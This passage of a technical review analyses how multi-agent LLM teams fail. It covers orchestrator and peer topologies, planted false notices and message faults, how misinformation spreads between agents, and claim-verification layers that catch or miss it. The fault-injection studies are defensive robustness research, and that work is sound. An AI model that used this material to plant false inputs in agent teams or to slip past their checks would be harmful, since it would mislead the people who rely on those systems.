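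Centralized teams completed 46.3% of tasks, while independent teams completed 37.0%. This gap is the study's best evidence for having an orchestrator, but its size varies by model. On web research with GPT-5.2, independent teams did worse than a single agent (35% against 45%). With Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, they did better than a single agent (40% against 36%, and 36% against 34%). Centralized teams did better than both independent teams and single agents with all three models, reaching 48%, 44% and 48% respectively.

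### Mixed teams

If the orchestrator is the weak point of a centralized team, it should use the best model. Kim and colleagues tested this on web research by combining a strong and a weak model from the same company.

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
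| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

With all three companies' models, the team did better with strong workers than with a strong orchestrator. Kim and colleagues suggest that the workers' ability matters more. But a centralized team has three workers and one orchestrator, so the better teams also had three strong agents instead of one. Differences of two to five points on 100 questions could also be due to chance. The larger losses for GPT and Gemini are more informative, because a weak model in either role lowered the score by at least 13 points.

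The Claude result is also uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about what Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored when it filled every role. The table of mixed teams implies 43%, but the paper gives 32% elsewhere. If 32% is correct, a weak orchestrator improved the team's score by ten points.

Mixing models did less harm in peer teams. Six mixed peer teams scored two points higher on average than teams using only the stronger model, with individual results ranging from six points worse to six points better.

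These results don't show whether using different base models would keep workers from failing together. Only one team combined models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers. It scored 17%, the lowest of all the mixed teams and half of GPT-5's score when it filled every role. The workers' errors might still have been less correlated than those of three copies of one model, but the whole team's success rate doesn't measure that.

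### Average success and shared failure

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* describes Kim and colleagues' work as emphasizing that agents can share failure modes. They can, but the comparison doesn't measure how often they do. Its main results are average success rates, which can't show whether the workers in a team tend to fail on the same tasks.

The comparison also doesn't show where the faults entered. Kim and colleagues observed the agents' natural mistakes and didn't plant any, so their results don't show what a team does when its orchestrator is wrong. The checkpoint evidence could come mostly from workers' mistakes that the orchestrator caught, in which case it would reveal little about the orchestrator's own mistakes. Other experimenters have since planted false statements at the orchestrator and at workers to see how teams respond.

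Each task had its own run, so an orchestrator's misreading of one financial question could not affect the next. But many runs shared the same model and prompts, and a fault in either could have affected all of them. Such a fault would lower the average, as would a hard task, so the average alone cannot distinguish between them.

Kim and colleagues have released the result of every task in all 260 configurations, and these data could answer part of this. Researchers could count how often two models fail on the same tasks in centralized teams, and compare that with how often the same two models do so when working alone. They need the second count because hard tasks make any two systems fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. To measure correlation among the workers within a team, they would also need to grade each worker's contribution separately.

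### Kinds of failure in three frameworks

Topology could also affect what kind of failure occurs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, examined 851 execution traces that earlier researchers had labeled for 14 types of failure. They found that the mix of types differed by topology (χ² = 409.9, *p* ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if topology and type of failure were unrelated.

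In *layered* systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, agents more often withheld information or ignored what they had received. Centralized systems had more trouble checking the result. Liu and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator's standard for a finished job drifts from what the workers are doing. In systems with a message pool that every agent can read and write to, agents more often violated the specification or acted inconsistently with their own reasoning.

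Liu and colleagues labeled each system's topology by the communication pattern its developers had declared, and confirmed the label against a published survey and the votes of language models that read the traces. But the data can't separate the effect of topology from that of software. All 256 layered traces came from the ChatDev framework, all 165 centralized ones from Magentic, and all 430 with a shared pool from MetaGPT. Any difference between these frameworks in their prompts, tools or typical tasks would look like an effect of topology. This problem affects the result for centralized systems, which would otherwise matter for the checkpoint argument because it locates the trouble in the check itself.

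Wang and colleagues' Magentic-One runs are an example of how this could happen. A content filter cut many of them short, and an annotator could easily record such a run as a failure to check the result, although the cause had nothing to do with who sent messages to whom.

The *p*-value should also be treated with caution, because the standard χ² test assumes that the counted items are independent, and one trace can have several types of failure. The reported 39 degrees of freedom are for a table of four topologies and 14 failure types, since (4 − 1) × (14 − 1) = 39. But the 851 traces include no peer systems and cover only three topologies, which would give 26. A χ² of 409.9 would be extreme in either case, so the three frameworks very probably fail in different ways.

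Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of topology from those of software by building all four topologies, including a peer one, in a single framework and running each 102 times. They report that the characteristic failures remained broadly the same. However, they planted seven kinds of faults in most of these runs, so the mix of failures partly reflects those faults.

Their test of automatic diagnosis is another reason to suspect that the software explains much of the pattern. They asked a small model, gpt-mini, to identify the failures in each trace, with and without information about the topology and its usual failures. On the 851 traces, where naming the topology also identifies the framework, this information doubled the model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 (1 is perfect). On 961 traces from other systems, which contained planted faults, it raised the score only from 0.304 to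 0.321.

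## A false statement planted at the coordinator or at a worker

Kim and colleagues observed mistakes that agents made on their own, so their results can't show how a team responds when the orchestrator specifically is wrong. Other researchers have deliberately made one agent err, sometimes a worker and sometimes the orchestrator. Teams with an agent in charge coped relatively well with a faulty worker, but a false statement in the orchestrator's instructions reached every agent.

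### Faulty workers in three kinds of team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares six multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents exchange messages in both directions. In a hierarchical team, one agent ranks above the others, which may also talk to each other.

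In the main experiment, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as the coder, the problem solver or a debater, and never the judge or planner. Huang and colleagues introduced faults in two ways. They either rewrote the agent's role description to make the agent commit subtle mistakes, or altered its messages on their way to the rest of the team, replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. They worked on 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with a hidden trap, 100 translations and 80 judgements of which of two answers was better.

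| Structure | Systems | Score without faults (out of 100) | Points lost with one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 61.4 | 23.7 |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | 60.9 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 60.4 | 5.5 |

The hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points, about 9% of their score. Huang and colleagues attribute the small loss to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers from agents that worked on the same subtask. This arrangement is closer to a panel with a judge than to an orchestrator that gives each worker a different chapter. The orchestrator of the battery report receives only one chapter on prices and has nothing to compare it with.

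The averaging also favours the hierarchical teams. Two of the other systems, Self-collaboration and SPP, only write code, and code lost 22.6 points on average, against 4.7 to 9.9 for the other tasks. The published averages are consistent with code supplying two of the five results for the linear and flat structures, but two of eight for the hierarchical one. A structure with average losses on every task would lose 13.0 points under the first weighting and 10.6 under the second. That difference is about half the gap between flat and hierarchical teams, but only a small part of the gap between linear and hierarchical teams.

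On code alone, most of the hierarchical advantage came from MAD, a debate with a judge. With GPT-3.5 and altered messages, MAD lost 8.5 points, while AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost 23.2, the same as the linear MetaGPT.

In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues found that a fault did more damage when it was higher in the agent hierarchy. On code, Camel scored 29.3 when the agent carrying out instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving them was. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. These are differences of seven or eight problems out of 164. On the arithmetic questions, the researchers made a second AgentVerse agent faulty in addition to the solver. When they introduced the faults by rewriting role descriptions, AgentVerse scored 14 with the critic as the second faulty agent and 2 with the planner. When they altered messages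 instead, the scores were 14 and 12, a difference of one answer out of 50.

### The same notice at the orchestrator and at a worker

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested the effect of an agent's position in the team. They put an outdated notice about a data source being moved into one agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. An agent adopts the notice if its output carries the notice forward or relies on it, but mentioning the notice to reject it doesn't count. Without that exclusion, a team that caught the error could be counted as one that accepted it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic judge that made this mistake.

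They compared the two positions in CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks in which an orchestrator directs three workers.

| Framework | Adoption when the notice starts at the orchestrator | Adoption when it starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

They also planted the notice at the first agent to act in six frameworks with three or four agents each. In five of them, every agent ended up adopting it. In the sixth, LangChain, a chain of four agents, an average of 89.2% did, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points. Several of the teams included a reviewer, which didn't reliably stop the spread. The five included AutoGen and CAMEL, the two frameworks in which agents share one conversation, so a false statement can reach every agent without an orchestrator. The results tables don't include the number of runs, so it's hard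 to judge how precise the 9.7% and 15.9% are.

The 100% figures apply to a fault in the operator's standing instructions, which an orchestrator is meant to pass on and agents are built to follow. Plain false claims had much less effect when Xie and colleagues inserted them as ordinary messages. In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, such a claim affected the final result in at most 11.7% of 60 runs on any set of tasks. The highest figure in any framework was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on multi-step calculations.

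The worker figures are surprisingly low, since adoption in a team of four is already 25% if only the worker with the notice adopts it. An average of 9.7% means that in most LangGraph runs not even that worker adopted it, unless the published rate is something other than the share of agents that had adopted the notice by the end. LangGraph's orchestrator calls workers one at a time, and a worker that it never calls can't pass anything on. Some of the errors may therefore never have reached the orchestrator, although Xie and colleagues interpret the figure as evidence that it blocks errors from workers.

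### A model of how a statement spreads

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those for infectious diseases. It has two parameters. The transmission probability, τ, is the chance that an agent adopts a statement in a given round because of one other agent's message. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent which has adopted the statement drops it in the next round. (The paper writes β for the first, but it has nothing to do with the beta factor.)

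Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the statement by round *t*. A message from agent *j* makes agent *i* adopt it with probability τ*s*ⱼ, so it fails to do so with probability 1 − τ*s*ⱼ. If the messages act independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms. Adding the agents that already hold the statement and don't drop it gives

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl[1-s_i(t)\bigr]\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\tau s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

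where the product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads.

At the start, when all the probabilities are small, the last bracket is close to τ times the sum of the *s*ⱼ. The early spread therefore depends on how quickly the numbers grow when each agent's number is repeatedly replaced by the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The growth factor per step is λ, the largest eigenvalue of the message graph. One can find λ by looking for a set of positive numbers that keep their proportions under this replacement.

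For an orchestrator and four workers, the numbers are 2 for the orchestrator and 1 for each worker. The orchestrator reads the four workers, whose numbers add up to 4, and each worker reads only the orchestrator, whose number is 2. Each total is twice the reading agent's own number, so λ = 2. In a full mesh of five agents, each agent can have the number 1, and the numbers of the four agents it reads add up to 4, so λ = 4. In general, λ is √(*n* − 1) for a star of *n* agents and *n* − 1 for a full mesh.

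In each early round, adoption grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + τλ. The statement spreads if this exceeds 1, which means

$$\tau\lambda > \delta.$$

If agents drop a false statement 10% of the time, it spreads in the five-agent star when the transmission probability τ is above 0.05 and in the mesh when τ is above 0.025. The threshold is lower in the mesh because an agent that adopts the statement can pass it directly to all the others.

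The eigenvalue describes the whole graph and hides the importance of the starting position. Suppose τ = 0.3 and no agent ever drops the statement. The full formula gives these expected numbers of adopters among five agents, including the one where the statement starts:

| Starting position | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator of a star | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
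| Worker in a star | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Any agent in a mesh | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

In the first round, any member of the mesh can reach as many agents as the orchestrator can in the star. From the second round, the false statement spreads faster in the mesh because new adopters also write to everyone. In the star, a worker's statement has to pass through the orchestrator before any other worker can see it. If the false statement is equally likely to start at any of the five agents, the average number of adopters after three rounds is 2.6 in the star and 4.4 in the mesh.

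This comparison assumes the same τ in both. Xie and colleagues estimated separate values from 20 trials per topology, with five agents and five rounds:

| Topology | τ | δ | λ | τλ | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

A single message was much more effective in the star than in the mesh, perhaps because a worker with one correspondent has no other messages to rely on. This difference nearly cancels the mesh's advantage in links. With these values, a statement that starts at the orchestrator is expected to have 3.7 adopters after one round, compared with 2.5 in the mesh.

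### Problems with the model

The fitted recovery rates are close to zero, which is unsurprising given how Xie and colleagues estimated them. They used a random codeword instead of a false statement, and counted an agent as affected if the codeword appeared in its output. The codeword was meaningless, so agents had no factual reason to drop it. The fits therefore measure how well agents pass on text, and provide little evidence of how often they correct errors.

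A recovery rate of zero also makes the growth condition nearly useless, because any positive τ then satisfies it in a star or mesh. Xie and colleagues propose the ratio τλ/δ as an early measure of risk, but it is 59 for the mesh and undefined for the star. They recommend the inequality instead when δ is near zero, and describe the ratio as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

The chain shows that the eigenvalue can fail as a measure of danger. Its λ is 0 because no message returns to an agent that has already acted, so nothing can grow by circulating. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents by passing from each one to the next.

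The model also underestimates how much the starting position matters. Its early-growth approximation makes the orchestrator of a four-agent team √3, or about 1.7, times as influential as a worker, but the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. With the fitted values for the star, the full formula predicts that a statement from a worker will reach 88% of such a team within three rounds, but the measured figures were 9.7% and 15.9%. The fitting procedure could not have revealed this error because it starts every agent at the same level of adoption. One likely explanation is that the links are stronger from orchestrator to worker than in the other direction, since workers carry out what the orchestrator writes, while the orchestrator can ignore a worker's report.

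Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid this by estimating each agent's response separately. They run the same question with and without an error, measure how much each agent's input and output change, and combine these responses along the paths that messages take. They tested the method with three Qwen models on six workflows, including a hierarchical one, parallel voting and a mesh. The predicted and measured rankings of how strongly errors spread had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.04 to 0.27 for predictions that used a single number to relate the original error to the final one. The method is better at ranking than at predicting size, for which its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the single number.

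An error in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average across the six workflows, far less than when all the agents received the same error. An outdated notice can be widely adopted by the agents without making the final answer wrong.

### Faults passed along a chain of steps

The number of steps that depend on one another also affects how far a fault spreads. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted faults near the start of arithmetic chains in which each stage uses the previous result. One Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, carried out all the stages, so the experiment only simulated a team of agents.

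Recovery depended on the kind of fault. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always reached the right final answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it recovered in 30% of 30 runs. It never recovered from a false value in its context, from conflicting results or from a step taken too early. A wrong number is harder to notice than a failed tool because it looks like any other number. When the same calculation was presented as a loan approval, recovery from tool faults fell to 70% and recovery from ambiguous instructions rose to 40%, while the other three stayed at zero. Retrying didn't repair those three because the false value was still there on the second attempt.

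For the four kinds of fault other than tool failures, the average number of later stages with wrong results rose from 0.93 in chains of three stages to 2.80 in chains of five and 4.67 in chains of seven. Much of this increase follows from the design. If every stage uses the previous result, an uncorrected error affects more stages in a longer chain.

Chen and colleagues also varied the *routing policy*, the rule that decides how to handle each step, for example by calling a tool or dividing the step further. They used a fixed rule, a keyword rule and a rule with automatic retries as the baseline, and compared these with a language model acting as the router.

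| Length of chain | Later stages with wrong results, baseline rules | With the model as router |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 0.83 |

The router had permission to make corrections and had received the correct value from the previous stage. When Chen and colleagues removed that value in another test, the router's recovery rate fell from 67% to 8%, about the same as the baseline. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from having a trustworthy number to compare with, which makes the router a weaker case for an intelligent orchestrator than it seems. An orchestrator checking a chapter on battery prices would need a similar reference, such as the web pages the worker used.

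### Where ordinary mistakes start

Planted faults show what happens after an orchestrator goes wrong, but not how often it does. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 20 questions to look for unplanted mistakes in three systems that write research reports with citations. They took sentences from the final reports that the cited sources didn't support and traced each one back through the agents' work.

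| System | Share of final errors that start at the orchestrator | Orchestrator's error rate per sentence | Highest error rate of any other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | 30.9% | 70.8% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | 16.8% | 61.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | 92.5% | 50.0% |

In the first two systems, the orchestrator was one of the most careful agents but still produced most of the errors that readers would see. It writes or edits the final text, while much of what the other agents write never reaches the reader. The tracing method may also inflate the orchestrator's share of errors. The method starts with the agent that produced the report and stops at the first agent whose own step contains an error, so a mistake by the orchestrator can hide an earlier one in the same sentence.

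Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations. The orchestrator makes these errors while assembling the report, which is too late to make workers fail together. A mistaken plan is more likely to do that. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes 18–29% of failures to orchestrators or planners, and finds that failures in two hand-built systems cluster in the early steps, when the orchestrator plans the task and assigns the work.

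### Checks on the orchestrator's messages

If the orchestrator's messages can mislead every other agent, an obvious defence is to check them before delivery, which leaves the topology unchanged. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. If the record contradicts a claim, the layer returns the message to its sender for correction. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, what happens depends on the layer's setting. On "speed", the layer delivers the claim with a warning. On "balanced", it looks for evidence if the claim comes from an orchestrator or another agent that combines results or makes decisions. On "strict", it looks for evidence on every such claim.

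Each setting was run 360 times on each of three frameworks. The tests included plain false claims and deliberately deceptive ones, which are much harder to stop, and the table averages over both.

| Setting | Final results free of the false claim | The same, LangGraph only | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 25% | 12,700 | 92 |
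| Speed | 89% | 76% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 86% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 85% | 57,600 | 218 |

Balanced has more checks on influential agents than Speed. Across the three frameworks, the extra checks added four percentage points but used 45% more tokens and took 20% more time. In LangGraph, the only one of the three with an orchestrator, they added ten points but used more than two and a half times as many tokens. Also checking every agent's uncertain claims brought no further gain in LangGraph.

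The extra checks on the orchestrator made no clear difference for plain false claims. In LangGraph, such a claim affected 7 of 120 final results with Speed and 5 of 120 with Balanced. The layer as a whole was more useful in MetaGPT, where such a claim affected 21% of results without any checks and 2.5% with Balanced.

A check has to stop false claims as well as detect them. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection step but removed the step that blocks or returns false claims, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without any defence. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary runs of Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress. The ledger helped the orchestrator detect a problem in 41% of the failed runs, but the detection didn't lead to an effective response.

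Xie and colleagues verified claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves. The router's results in the arithmetic chains also depended on having a trusted source of this kind. A company researching a new question won't usually have one. Code is easier to check because more of the evidence is in the code itself. A faulty coder had lowered Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues brought it back to 75.0 by adding an agent that reviewed every message and telling the other agents to challenge what they received.

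Simpler changes can help with ordinary mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues added one instruction to AI-Q's orchestrator, telling it not to use information without a citation. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, with no loss in report quality. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes had almost the same effect, at 69.7%. Both results come from 50 questions and have standard errors of three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

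The orchestrator isn't always the best agent to give extra evidence to. Yu and colleagues used their estimates to choose one agent in each workflow and gave it retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them only to the chosen one. Retrieval for every agent was clearly more accurate with only one of the three models, and it was four points less accurate with the largest.

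## Lost messages and false inputs that reach every agent

The planted statements in the previous experiments mostly started at a single agent. Faults can also affect a message between two agents or a document that every agent reads. Researchers tested both situations in late 2026. A second route for the worker's evidence often keeps the job from failing when a message is lost. Extra agents help much less when they all read the same false document, because they start from the same error.

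### Three workflows with planted message faults

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in multi-agent systems, including message faults. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later studied message faults alone in *When Messages Go Wrong*, with more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks included running an online shop, answering questions about a forum, repairing software and doing office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash or a Qwen model with 9 or 27 billion parameters.

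| Workflow | How the worker's evidence reaches the final decision |
|---|---|
| Sequential | A planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent |
| Flat | The same chain, plus a direct branch from the worker to the decision agent |
| Hierarchical | A supervisor instructs the worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides |

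The "flat" workflow is the sequential chain with one extra connection, although its name suggests a team of peers with no one in charge. The comparison therefore tests the value of a second path for the evidence. It can't show whether workers under an orchestrator fail together, because the hierarchical workflow has only one worker.

Zhou and colleagues intercepted messages between sender and receiver. In the main comparison, one type of fault removed the request to the worker. The other five affected the evidence the worker sent to the verifier or supervisor: it was lost, arrived too late, arrived incomplete, had its content altered, or was replaced by an older message. In the 15,882 runs where a fault took effect, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%.

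Hard tasks don't explain the low figures. Among runs that had succeeded without a fault, about 97% of those in the sequential and hierarchical workflows failed when a fault was present, as did 37% to 62% of those in the flat workflow, depending on the model.

The design explains much of the gap, though. Five of the six fault types affected the one message that the extra branch bypasses, and the branch carried a copy of the evidence from before the interception, so those faults could not reach it. On many tasks, a run also counted as a success only if the expected evidence supported the answer, which can hardly happen in a chain that has lost its only copy of the evidence. The 53% and 3% therefore show how much a second path can help when the fault doesn't reach it, and a company shouldn't expect a gap of that size in ordinary operation.

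Planting faults does not show how often they occur in ordinary operation. Zhou and colleagues also planted 3,600 faults in the underlying network, and 36% of them produced no recorded symptom at the agent level. Damaged data packets never led an agent to accept altered content. Altered content is probably more likely to come from the agents' messaging software or from the agents themselves.

### When the message gets lost

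Whether a lost message makes a job fail can depend on the stage at which it is lost. Zhou and colleagues compared losses at three stages: the request to the worker, the return of the tool result to the workflow, and the handoff of the finished evidence. The table shows how often DeepSeek agents still completed shop-administration tasks that they had completed when there was no fault.

| Workflow | Request lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost |
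|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The worker calls its tools repeatedly in these tasks, so it may be able to recover what it lost. Among 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost a tool result, 82 received another table of data later, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The worker had finished using its tools by the time of the evidence handoff, and none of the 110 matching runs that lost the evidence called a tool again. The flat workflow succeeded because the decision agent already had the evidence from the other branch.

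The agents had no such second chance in the forum, software and office tasks, where every run failed in all three workflows if the request or the tool result disappeared. If the finished evidence disappeared, the flat workflow still succeeded in 93–100% of forum runs, 79–100% of software runs and 43–100% of office runs, depending on the model, but in only 0–53% of shopping runs.

Across all tasks, the flat workflow succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one when the evidence got lost. When an earlier message got lost, the difference was less than one point because the branch had nothing to pass on. If messages were equally likely to get lost at each of the three stages, the flat workflow's average advantage would be about 22 points.

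### Changing the workflow or the model

For a company whose agents lose messages, changing the workflow may help more than buying a better model. Zhou and colleagues compared the two changes on 1,408 combinations of task, fault and repetition, each run with every model and workflow. Switching to the flat workflow turned 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures into successes, while switching the model did so for 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes repaired almost entirely different failures.

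The improvement from the flat workflow was 17.5 to 23.4 points here, well below the 50 points in the main comparison. It was probably smaller because more of these faults occurred before the evidence existed.

The small effect of the model is unsurprising because no model can read a message that never arrived. The choice of model mattered more in the flat workflow, where the decision agent still had some information to use. The three models were also fairly modest. This comparison is good evidence about lost information, but it provides little evidence about whether a stronger model would make fewer mistakes in planning or reasoning.

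### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure *silent* if the run continues after the fault, without an immediate rejection or stop, and later fails. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent.

| Fault | Share of its failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Older message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
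| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

The software can detect a missing message because some agent is waiting for it, but a message with parts missing can still look valid. In one forum task, the worker's evidence arrived without three required fields, and the verifier accepted it. The run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct, because the evidence no longer supported it. Some of the silent failures are therefore correct answers without proper support, which a user may or may not consider serious.

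The second path barely reduced silent failures. Among runs with complete records, 94.6% failed in the sequential workflow and 32.1% in the flat one, but the share that failed silently only dropped from 17.6% to 16.6%. More than half of the failures in the flat workflow were silent.

An intact copy of the evidence did reach the decision agent through the branch, but that evidently isn't enough if the workflow also accepts the damaged copy. On software repairs in the flat workflow, altered evidence caused failure in only 3.1% of runs, while evidence with missing parts caused it in every run. On shopping tasks, altered evidence caused failure in 99.6% of runs, compared with 53.0% for evidence with missing parts. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to what each task requires as proof.

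### Repairing the fault

Zhou and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. One resends messages and discards duplicates. The other checks the evidence against the task's requirements and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent. Of 106 failures, resending repaired 67.9% and checking the evidence repaired the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap. Resending raised the success rate after a lost message from 0% to 100%, so a company worried only about lost messages may not need a second branch. Checking the evidence raised the success rate from 55.6% to 100% when parts of the evidence were missing.

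Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, also found that the repair should fit the fault. With one recovery attempt per task, an orchestrator that chose its repair by fault type completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for one that only retried. In a separate test with plausible but wrong outputs, adding a check reduced silent failures to zero. But they used simulated tools and a fixed list of fault types, and real use will produce errors that the designers of a check didn't foresee.

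Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy is unaffected by the fault. Zhou and colleagues tested this by altering the evidence in more and more places. Each entry below is the number of successes in 18 runs.

| Where the fault struck | Sequential | Sequential with repairs | Flat | Flat with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The first handoff and the repair deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
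| Every path, including the extra branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the repairs and the extra branch back each other up, but both fail if a single fault reaches them. Forwarding another copy of the altered evidence doesn't help because the copy contains the same error, so the worker has to recheck the original source.

### The same false input for one agent or for all

If the original source is wrong, every agent that reads it may be misled. Yu and colleagues measured the damage using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used a language model to change a concrete detail in a text, such as a name, date or quantity. The altered version went either to every agent that reads the shared input (*common exposure*) or to only one agent (*localized exposure*).

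Common exposure lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on which of three Qwen models the agents used, while localized exposure lowered it by only about 2 to 4. These figures are averages over six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. Common exposure did more damage in every combination of model and workflow.

The results for individual workflows are much less informative. Yu and colleagues give exact figures for only two, both with the 14-billion-parameter model. Under common exposure, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. They show voting, debate and the hierarchy only as bars in a chart, and give no confidence intervals for the differences between workflows. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a hierarchy copes with a shared false input better or worse than voting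 or debate. The mesh and the feedback loop may also be extreme cases, so the gap between them may exaggerate how much the workflow usually matters.

The mesh collapsed in that experiment, but meshes did well in another. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, replaced the answers of selected agents with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and less in meshes and fully connected networks. The two studies used different models and measures, but a plausible explanation for both results is that an agent in a mesh that receives one bad answer also receives several good ones, but if all the agents have read the same false text, the other answers confirm it.

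### One, two or three misinformed agents

Yu and colleagues compared groups with one misinformed agent to groups in which every agent was misinformed, but tested nothing in between. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all three of a group's agents. At each level of exposure, they compared groups that debate with groups that only vote. The debates ended either in a vote or in what they call consensus, where the last speaker's answer becomes the group's answer.

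The table gives the share of right answers to 114 questions of moral judgement, averaged over three open models: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents that read the false passage | Vote without discussion | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| One | 86% | 77% | 68% |
| Two | 37% | 56% | 57% |
| All three | 28% | 44% | 47% |

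One misinformed agent barely lowers the accuracy of a plain vote because the other two outvote it. When two are misinformed, they outvote the third, and accuracy drops by almost 50 points. Accuracy falls more gradually with debate because one misinformed agent does more damage than in a vote, but discussion recovers some right answers when most of the agents have read the false passage. On 183 commonsense puzzles, the pattern was the same but weaker. A plain vote scored 80% with one misinformed agent and 46% with three, while a debate followed by a vote scored about 75% and 49%.

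Becker and colleagues conclude that debate seems to resist a single misinformed agent only because the uninformed ones outnumber it. The misinformed agent had more influence than an uninformed one because it disagreed with the others more often and sometimes spoke last. Its answer prevailed in 24% to 62% of debates when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. It wasn't unusually persuasive, since agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted an uninformed agent's.

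The advantage of speaking last may matter for orchestrators too, since an orchestrator usually writes the final answer after reading the workers' contributions. If it has read a false document, whether or not the workers have too, no later vote can correct any resulting error.

Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning the agents that the extra passage they had been given might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the same false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote. It did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier agent never raised accuracy. The verifier listed unsupported claims just before the vote, when the agents had already stated their answers.

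### A second path and a second source

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues show that redundancy depends on how many of the paths a fault can reach. Adding agents or messages does not help if the fault reaches them too. In Zhou and colleagues' flat workflow, the evidence split into two paths before the fault affected one of them. Under common exposure, the fault is already in the text when the paths divide, so every agent passes it on. The shared text is a coupling factor, like the technician who sets all three valves.

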